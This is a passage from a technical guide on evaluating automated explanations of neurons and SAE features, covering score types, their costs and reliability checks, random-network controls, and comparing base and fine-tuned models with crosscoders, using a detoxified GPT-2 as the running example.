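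The same ratings yield a responsiveness score, |2·AUC − 1|, which measures how well activation separates passages with the concept from passages without it. A related score, clarity, applies the same formula to new passages that a language model writes from the explanation, with random text for comparison. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which tests explanations written in a structured language, also uses these scores.

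### Intervention scoring

Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores depend only on a neuron's activation m_i. If fine-tuning changed the neuron's value vector v_i, or how later layers respond to it, all four scores could stay the same while the neuron's effect on the output became quite different. This is a serious gap, because someone inspecting a fine-tuned model usually wants to explain a change in output. The scores also fail for a neuron that fine-tuning has silenced, because no passages activate it.

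Intervention scoring, which EleutherAI introduced in the same 2024 paper, tests the component's effect directly. The explanation is an output-based one, written from the tokens that the feature promotes when amplified. The inspector then takes 30 other prompts, each cut off at the first token on which the feature is active, and has the model continue each one for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The scorer reads each continuation, followed by a statement that the passage contains "an amplified amount of" something, and the inspector records how probable the explanation is as the ending. The score is the average increase in log probability:

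S = E_x[ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

Here x is a prompt, z is the explanation, i is a continuation with the intervention, and g is a continuation without it. Suppose the explanation is "insults", and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.001 after the normal continuation (g) and 0.004 after the amplified one (i). That prompt contributes ln 4, about 1.39.

A strong enough intervention makes a model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. EleutherAI therefore compared features at equal intervention strength, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. It adjusted each feature's amplification until the divergence was within about 10% of a target. At equal strength, real SAE features scored higher than features of an SAE with random weights, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled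 ones.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. For example, one feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fits the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6. Discarding every component with a low detection or fuzzing score would therefore remove some whose effect on the output is easy to describe.

Matching strength in this way suits comparisons within one model, but it can hide a difference between two models. If fine-tuning halved a neuron's effect, the inspector would amplify the neuron more until the output moved as far as before. For a before-and-after comparison, it is better to add the same amount of activation in both models, on the same prompts, and report the divergence along with the score. Amplification also shows what a component can do, which may be more than it does in normal use.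 This is useful after detoxification, because the mechanism has survived if a neuron that is now almost inactive still produces insults when amplified.

Puri and colleagues' causal score, faithfulness, is simpler. They scale the component's activation by several factors, let the model write, and have a language model judge how often the concept appears:

faithfulness = max(R_max − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0)

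R_max is the highest share of outputs that express the concept at any factor, and R_0 is the share with the component switched off. If the share rises from 0.1 to 0.4, faithfulness is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for SAE features. Part of that gap may come from the method. Puri and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation on random text, which was often close to zero, but scaled SAE features from their maximum. They also warn that the score works poorly for components that suppress a concept, and that they did not check whether the steered text still made sense.

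### Typical scores and costs

The next table gives median scores from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, along with the cost of scoring 100,000 components on 100 passages each.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 | not reported |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
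| The same, explained by people | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 | not reported |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 | not reported |
| Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | $676 | $588 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6,200 | $5,500 | $31,500 to $219,100 |

A detection score of 0.74 is ordinary for an SAE feature, and human explanations did no better. The neurons scored barely above chance, even though EleutherAI counted only the 32 most active ones on each token. Tigges and colleagues reached 95% accuracy with neurons, but they used a newer model, a different explainer and different passages, so it is unclear which of these accounts for the difference.

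The cheapest way to run simulation is to read the predictions for all tokens from the scorer's probabilities in a single pass, but providers of closed models generally do not expose those probabilities. Predicting token by token costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Embedding scoring costs only about $50 per 100,000 features.

EleutherAI also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59, surprisal at 0.34 and embedding at 0.32. Fuzzing scores also correlated more closely with simulation scores (0.75) than detection scores did (0.44).

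### Sanity checks for the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scoring formulas themselves. They observed that nearly every score based on activity compares two lists, one of the component's activation on each text or token and one of labels for whether the explanation applies there. Nineteen existing methods fit this framework. They differ in where the labels come from, which texts they use, whether they work on tokens or whole inputs, and which formula, or metric, compares the lists.

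Oikarinen and colleagues test a metric by corrupting the labels of a correct explanation and checking whether the score falls, as it should. Their missing labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. Their extra labels test adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A metric passes if the score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised ones that match their concept perfectly.

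Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the metrics underlying detection, fuzzing and purity, though not under those names. The percentages below give the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | Where inspectors use it | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
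|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all texts | simulation on random text | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Correlation, top-and-random | simulation as often run | 88% | 60% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | detection, fuzzing | 99% | 54% | fail |
| AUC | detection, fuzzing | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Average precision, ranked by activation | purity | 99% | 96% | borderline |
| F1 score | precision and recall together | 94% | 100% | pass |
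| Recall | checking only the top passages | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Precision | checking only texts that fit | 46% | 100% | fail |

Most of the failures come from rare activity. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 passages and a correct explanation applies to exactly those 10. The extra labels test adds 10 wrong positive labels, so half of the positive predictions are now false. Balanced accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.9995, because the 10 errors are a small fraction of the 9,990 inactive passages. The F1 score drops to 0.67 and the correlation to about 0.71.

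The same arithmetic applies to the detection example above, where the scorer wrongly accepted 3 of 10 inactive texts and still reached 0.80. If the component is active in 1% of ordinary text, only about 3% of the texts that the explanation selects would really activate it, and the F1 score would be about 0.06. An inspector can correct for this by estimating the error rates on active and inactive texts separately and weighting them by how often the component is active. This requires many more inactive texts than usual. Even if the scorer makes no errors, the inspector needs about 300 inactive texts to be reasonably confident that the error rate on them is below 1%.

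Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, and cosine similarity passes even though it is sensitive to a component's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also used neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Neurons in the final layer may differ from those deeper inside a model, so this comparison of metrics is weaker evidence than the sanity checks. The framework does not cover explanations of a component's effect on the output.

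Detection is still useful, because it separates poor explanations from reasonable ones and agrees moderately well with human ratings. But a high detection score is not good evidence that an explanation is specific enough.

### Choosing scores for a purpose and a budget

Detection is the sensible default for screening a whole model. At EleutherAI's prices, using it to score all 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $580, and adding fuzzing would cost about $660 more. If detection is too expensive, embedding scoring would cost about $50 and could pick out the worst explanations for rewriting, but it agrees too weakly with human ratings to be used for a final judgement. The costs differ mostly because the methods need different numbers of tokens.

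Better tests are worth running on a shortlist of 200 suspicious neurons. Token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $440 for all of them. The inspector should run the simulation on a uniform sample of text large enough to contain some activations, or oversample the active passages and correct for that when calculating the score. Purity is also worth measuring when the inspector wants to use a component as a detector, for example to flag abusive text, because a detector that is active on unrelated text will raise false alarms.

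Scores based on activity are not enough to establish that a component causes abuse or that detoxification changed its role. For either claim, the inspector should start with intervention scoring on both the original and detoxified models, even for components with poor detection scores. If detoxification has silenced a neuron, the prompts must come from passages that activated it in the original model.

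## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

Suppose an inspector scores the explanation "insults" for the same neuron in two models, and gets a detection score of 0.80 in the original GPT-2 but 0.65 in the detoxified one. The neuron may have changed, or the second run may have used harder passages. The 0.80 may also mean little if a scorer could have reached it without the explanation, or if a network with random weights would have scored as well. Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks cannot detect any of these problems, because they test the scoring formula and not the passages or the model.

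### Does the score repeat?

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a feature's score changes when the feature itself stays the same. They used SAEs for two open-weight models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and varied one pipeline choice at a time:

- Corpus: the Pile (the mixed web text used to train the SAEs), C4 (also web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
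- Draw: five random selections of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest, with a new explanation for each selection.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- Wording: the original explanation and three paraphrases of it.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the scores between different features, and σ²_within is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If σ²_between is 0.03 and σ²_within is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. By convention, that counts as good, and an ICC below 0.5 counts as poor. When the ICC is near zero, two scores of the same feature differ about as much as the scores of two different features. The estimate can also be slightly negative. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

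| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, but only because it stayed consistent when the explainer or the wording changed. Like every other score, it had poor repeatability across draws, and simulation had none. Fuzzing was unreliable in every row, and its low values for paraphrases suggest that it depended more on an explanation's wording than on its meaning. This is awkward because fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in EleutherAI's comparison.

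Short tests probably explain some of the noise. Each feature here has only ten active and ten inactive passages. If a scorer classifies 70% of passages correctly, chance alone gives its balanced accuracy on a test of this size a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the features' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected ICC is about 0.49. With 100 passages of each kind, as EleutherAI used, the same calculation gives 0.90. Longer tests would not remove all of the variation, because the explainer also writes a different explanation for each draw.

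Researchers often use these scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared three designs and estimated how much of the total variance in each score came from the design and how much from each pipeline choice. For every score and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the design did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. These shares are approximate because the experiment did not cover every combination of choices. It also used only one layer of each model and one scorer.

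Scores can legitimately differ between corpora when a feature is specialised. A feature for Python syntax should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub, and van der Ben and colleagues warn against treating such specialisation as noise. But specialisation cannot explain every disagreement. The Pile and C4 are both general web text, yet their lists of the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped less than two random lists would. A neuron that responds to slurs is also specialised, so an inspector of a detoxified model should repeat the draws within one corpus of abusive text before comparing corpora.

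Averages were steadier than individual scores. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. An inspector can therefore trust a statement about 500 neurons as a group more than a ranking of them. The explanations stayed similar even when their scores varied widely, so comparing explanations can't replace repeating the scoring.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check. The inspector repeats the evaluation with new draws and requires an ICC of at least 0.5. The lists of top features must also overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict, where overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. The overlap requirement is lenient. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share only one feature have an overlap of 1/19, about 2.6 times the chance level. An inspector who wants to identify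 individual neurons should require much more overlap.

In a before-and-after comparison, the inspector should use the same passages for both models in every draw, and average the differences between their scores.

### Could the scorer have guessed?

A score can be repeatable even if it doesn't depend on the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well simple rules perform using only the way the software assembled the test, without the explanation or the words of the passage.

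The clearest case comes from fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for an SAE on GPT-2 small. In passages where the feature is active, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. Inactive passages have no such tokens, so the software marks random ones. It marks as many as the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up, and that average includes tokens below the 30% threshold. If a feature is typically active on four tokens per passage but only two reach the threshold, active passages get two marks and inactive ones get four. Across the stored runs, active passages averaged 1.9 marks and inactive passages averaged 3.6.

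Chen's count rule is given the number of marks on the inactive passages and labels any passage with a different number as active. Over 1,001 runs covering 500 features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

Knowing the inactive passages' count is a large advantage, so Chen also tried a rule that doesn't use it. This rule labels a passage as active if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. On 500 new features it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs with Gemma-2-2B, the difference was too uncertain to tell which did better. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. The rebuilt marks are probably right, since the same code reproduced the order of the passages in all 2,030 stored runs.

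Simulation also has shortcuts, which predict activations without using the explanation. Neuronpedia's passages for this SAE are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of the active passages. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gives a correlation of 0.732. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five strongest passages first. On a sample of 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five passages and none elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this shortcut. Detection avoids the problem with marks because its passages are unmarked.

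A shortcut in the data does not prove that scorers use it. Chen tested this by giving the inactive passages the same patterns of marks as the active ones. The count rule fell to chance, at 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only −0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied on them more. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when their central token was unmarked, compared with 4 points for Llama. The difficulty of those passages probably doesn't explain the gap, because Llama should then have had more trouble with them too.

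The risk is greater for a scorer trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages without any explanations, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations.

Chen therefore counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if

score(e) > S ≥ score(e′)

where e is the real explanation, e′ is a shuffled one that belongs to another component, and S is the best score of any rule that ignores explanations, on the same passages. The first inequality requires the scorer to do better than the shortcuts. The second checks that its advantage disappears when the explanation is wrong.

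Language models can meet this standard on better data. Chen cut 64-token passages from web text for 49 features so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the passage, which reduced the correlation of the central-token rule to 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019. Jev's result is more convincing because most of its score came from ranking the tokens within a passage correctly, whereas Llama scored only slightly above the 0.166 that a predictor would get if given only the true average activation of each passage.

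These results cast doubt on how high the scores should be, but Chen does not show that published rankings are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.732. That is only mildly reassuring, because the test for damaged rankings was weak. It failed in all 200 attempts to detect a position shortcut that Chen had planted in the data for about half the features. Van der Ben and colleagues' results are another reason to distrust rankings of individual features.

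Language models normally receive a special token at the start of a text. When Chen left it out, the activations for a typical feature had a correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when Chen included it. Anyone who looks up a neuron on Neuronpedia and then measures it in a fine-tuned model needs to handle this token the same way Neuronpedia does, or the neuron may seem to have changed when it hasn't.

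### Would a random network score as well?

A score may reveal little about what the model learned, even if it is repeatable and depends on the explanation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Others were randomized but kept the original token embeddings, and others were the models before training. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each SAE.

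In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, so the overlap seems to grow with model size. Scores dropped to about chance only in a further control that gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

That control suggests that the high scores arise because a given word always enters even a random network as the same vector. The layers change that vector without erasing it, so an SAE can still find a feature for the word. In layer 28 of one random copy, for example, a feature was active only on the ampersand, and its explanation scored a perfect 1.000. In the same layer of the trained model, a feature responded to part of the name "Procter & Gamble". The explainer described it as responding to fragments of words,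 and that explanation scored 0.713. The explanation from the random network scored higher because a single symbol is easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues suggest a measure that separates the two cases, the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens:

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's activation, across its strongest passages, that falls on token t. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, about 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, and some features had both high entropy and a high score. In random models, entropy was generally lower, and features with high entropy tended to have poor explanations.

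Someone inspecting a detoxified model may find a component whose explanation, "the word 'idiot'", is correct and has an excellent score, but a random network could contain a feature just like it. If detoxification changed how the model responds to hostility, the inspector needs components that are active on hostile sentences with different wording. High entropy, which means a component is active on many different tokens, isn't enough to identify them, since a component that is active on arbitrary tokens also has it.

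EleutherAI applied an SAE with random weights to a trained model, and it scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. Heap and colleagues instead trained SAEs on models with random weights, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Apparently, training an SAE is enough for it to pick up regularities in the text, even when the model is random.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested partly trained SAEs on trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. Parts of the SAE were held at or near their random starting values. In one version, the feature directions d_i were fixed. In another, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the matrix W was fixed, which leaves the pattern of each feature's activity largely random.

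A detection test on 200 features gave a mean accuracy of 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the looser version. With W fixed, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, which fits better with EleutherAI's low figure.

The near-tie between 0.90 and 0.88 shows that detection scores barely fall when the SAE is severely handicapped. It doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because a cosine of 0.8 with the random start leaves a lot of room for learning. A feature's direction can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction found in training. That learned part is large, since two random directions in Gemma's stream of 2,304 numbers typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The SAE could also still learn when each feature should be active.

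Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Ordinary SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.721 and SAEs with fixed directions reached up to 0.692, where chance is 0.5. Across all the models and layers tested, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons, each based on three training runs. So the measures detect some of what an SAE learns, although the gaps are often small.

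Earlier control experiments by SAE researchers gave more favourable results. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference between the first result and their own to model size. To explain the second, they point out that individual words are often both rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Both Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues criticise the measures and recommend routinely using random controls with them, but neither group concludes that SAEs learn nothing.

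Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an SAE could recover. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations, but almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. If SAEs behave similarly on real activations, a detoxification project that uses one trained on ordinary web text could miss rare forms of abuse altogether, however well the SAE's other features score.

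### Does the component do what the explanation implies?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Many of the explanations were wrong in simple ways. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The correlation between an explanation's F1 score and its simulation score was −0.1, so within this group a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation.

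The paper illustrates how a simulation score can miss an error in an explanation. In its example, a neuron is active on "2000", but the explanation predicts activity on both "2000" and "2001", so half of what it covers is wrong. The score is based on five of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the error will almost never lower the score. The remedy is to test the neuron on passages written to fit the explanation, as Puri and colleagues' clarity score does.

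The F1 test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero as active, including weak ones that may have little effect on the output.

For the causal test, the paper proposes simple tasks that depend on the concept in the explanation. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The experimenter then replaces the neuron's activation with the one from another prompt, such as "The year after 2001 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2002. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations showed little or no causal effect on tests like this.

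This result concerns single neurons in a 2019 model and explanations written by the 2023 version of GPT-4. If several neurons jointly encode the year, replacing one of them may not change the answer, even when its explanation is correct. The result is therefore stronger evidence against attributing a behaviour to one neuron than against explanations in general.

Causal tests later became a more regular part of evaluation, with EleutherAI's intervention scoring in 2024 and Puri and colleagues' faithfulness score in 2025. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, intervenes on many features at once. It replaces some of the SAE features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a training procedure to select which ones. A good intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts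 stay the same.

Korznikov and colleagues ran this benchmark on their partly random SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary SAE scored 0.720 and the version with loosely constrained directions scored 0.728. The version with fixed random directions scored about 0.56, which is clearly worse but still substantial. On one layer of Llama-3-8B, the three types scored 0.533, 0.519 and about 0.49, so the benchmark hardly separated them.

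A successful intervention does not by itself show that the features' explanations are right. The benchmark searches tens of thousands of features for a combination that works, and may find one even when no single feature stands for a country. Similarly, restoring 100 suspicious neurons in the detoxified GPT-2 could bring the insults back even if the explanations of those neurons are wrong. The inspector should therefore also restore 100 other neurons with similar levels of activity. The result would support the explanations used to select the suspicious neurons only if restoring those neurons had a clearly larger effect.

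### A checklist for scores

Before relying on activity-based scores for a shortlist of components, an inspector should do four things:

1. Shuffle the explanations. Score each component with another component's explanation, and check that the score falls to about chance. Toxic neurons also need a harder version of this check, because "insults" may fit dozens of them. If swapping explanations within the toxic group leaves the scores unchanged, the explanations describe the group but do not distinguish its members.
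2. Find the best explanation-free rule. Try to predict the answers on the same passages from the number of marks, the position of the tokens and the order of the passages, and report the best result next to the scorer's. If a rule comes close, give active and inactive passages the same patterns of marks, cut the passages at random points and shuffle them.
3. Repeat the draw. Use at least five draws, with the same passages for both models each time, and report the spread as well as the average. At EleutherAI's prices for Llama 3.1 70B, running detection on 200 neurons in two models with five draws costs about $12, and repeating it all with shuffled explanations doubles that. New explanations for each draw cost extra.
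4. Run a random-network control. Randomise the model's weights but keep the token embeddings, then apply the same pipeline. For neurons this requires no training. For SAE features it requires a new SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE they trained. If the control scores as well as the real model, the explanations may still be accurate, but the scores are no evidence that the components reflect anything the model learned.

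## Locating what fine-tuning changed inside the model

An inspector can compare two models component by component only if their components correspond. Neurons keep the same positions through fine-tuning, but SAE features come from a dictionary trained on one model's activations, usually the original's. The inspector can either reuse that dictionary and any existing explanations of its features on the fine-tuned model, or train a new dictionary.

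### Reusing the old dictionary or training a new one

Reusing a base model's SAE on its fine-tuned version takes little compute and often works. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) tested this on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The chat models predicted about as well when their activations were rebuilt with the base model's SAE as with their own. On Mistral-7B, though, the base SAE explained only 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own SAE. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B and on a few activations with unusually large norms, such as those at the start of a text. These activations were less than 1% of the total, but they caused errors further on.

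A fine-tuned model's activations can stay close to the original's on average even when individual features change a lot. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and ran their activations through SAEs that Google had trained on the original model. After 2,000 examples of safety training, the average cosine similarity with the original model in layer 22 was 0.980 for the activations and 0.707 for the SAE's feature activations. For a logical inference task, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557.

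Part of this gap has a simpler explanation than Chopra's, who takes it as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites features while the activations as a whole barely move. The activations had moved a fair amount, since a vector with a cosine of 0.96 to the original has a perpendicular part of √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28, more than a quarter of its length. The SAE also sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a slight change near the threshold can switch a feature on or off.

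To find the affected features, Chopra extracts the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, adds each direction to the original activations, and records which features switch on or off. According to their explanations on Neuronpedia, some of these features had nothing to do with the training task. A replication should also add random directions of the same size, because a feature close to its threshold may switch regardless of the direction.

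The old dictionary can make a feature look weaker when fine-tuning has only changed its direction. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the direction for insults until its cosine with the old direction is 0.8. The old feature then activates at roughly 80% of its former strength, even though the model represents insults as strongly as before. The rest ends up in the reconstruction error or on unrelated features. A concept that the original model lacked is a bigger problem, because the dictionary has no direction for it and can only approximate it with old features whose explanations describe other things. The reconstruction error tends to rise in both cases, so the inspector should measure it for both models on the same texts.

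Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model removes these problems but loses the correspondence between its features and those of the original SAE. Even two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts learn partly different features, so a feature that appears only in the new SAE may be there by chance. A closer fit also doesn't guarantee a more useful SAE. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and fewer active features than SAEs trained on base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-generated text.

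In 2024, Anthropic researchers proposed stage-wise model diffing, which further trains the base model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the fine-tuned model and tracks how each feature changes during that training.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, so every feature has a counterpart in the other model from the start. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method for comparing models in 2024. It has five steps:

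1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations, h_base and h_ft, at the same layer and token.
2. Feed both vectors to one encoder, which produces a single list of feature activations f_j.
3. Rebuild each model's activation from that list, using a separate direction for each feature in each model:

   ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j^base + b^base

   ĥ_ft = Σ_j f_j d_j^ft + b^ft

4. Train the encoder and both sets of directions to minimise

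   ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖)

5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

   Δ_norm(j) = ½ (1 + (‖d_j^ft‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^ft‖, ‖d_j^base‖))

Both models share f_j, so the length of each model's direction measures how strongly that model uses the feature. By the usual cut-offs, a feature with Δ_norm above 0.9 exists only in the fine-tuned model, one below 0.1 exists only in the base model, and one between 0.4 and 0.6 is shared. For example, lengths of 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model give a Δ_norm of 0.95.

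These labels are too coarse to show some effects of detoxification. If training weakens an insult feature by 20% everywhere, its lengths are 1 and 0.8, which gives a Δ_norm of 0.4, so the feature still counts as shared. An inspector should look at the Δ_norm values as well as the labels.

The labels can also be wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sparsity penalty makes shared features look specific to one model, and identified two ways this happens.

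In complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a weak feature from one of the models. Take a single concept that contributes an amount s to a model's activation, and hold everything else fixed. The crosscoder picks the contribution c that minimises

(s − c)² + λc

A concept of strength s gets a contribution of c = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a concept of strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model gets contributions of 0.8 and 0, respectively. Its Δ_norm is then 1, so the concept appears to come from fine-tuning even though the base model already had it.

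In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with activation f and two directions of length one adds 2f to the penalty. A base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature, each with activation f, together add the same amount, so training does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

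Their test for both errors, Latent Scaling, takes the fine-tuned direction of a suspicious feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations over many texts x_i:

β_base = argmin_β Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j^ft − h_base(x_i)‖²

The same calculation on the fine-tuned model gives β_ft. A ratio β_base / β_ft near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. To identify the error, the inspector splits the base activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed, then repeats the calculation on each. A high ratio for the missed part indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstructed part indicates decoupling.

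Minder and colleagues applied the test to crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed. A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It drops the penalty and keeps only the most active features across a batch of texts, so nothing pushes short directions to zero, and splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed, including one for false statements by the user and one for requests that rely on stereotypes.

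To test whether the features account for the chat model's behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ_norm, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of an answer, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%.

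All the features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of answers but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activation that the crosscoder could not rebuild carried at least as much of the chat behaviour as the features did. An inspector who reads only the feature list will miss that part. The list also does not show how features work together. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained crosscoders across the layers of a single small model. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained about 10% of the full set's performance.

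About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so the corpus for a chat model must contain formatted conversations. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now responds to different texts. Detoxification, for example, could easily make an existing refusal feature respond to insults.

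### Delta-Crosscoder

Chat training changes a model a great deal, but a narrow fine-tune may change it so little that the training objective of an ordinary crosscoder barely rewards representing the change. Only a few latents can be active at once, and they go to frequent features that both models share, because those reduce reconstruction error more.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, respond by making the difference between the models a training target of its own. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave the other 80% for features that may differ. They then add a term to the loss:

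L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ_j f_j (d_j^ft − d_j^base)‖²

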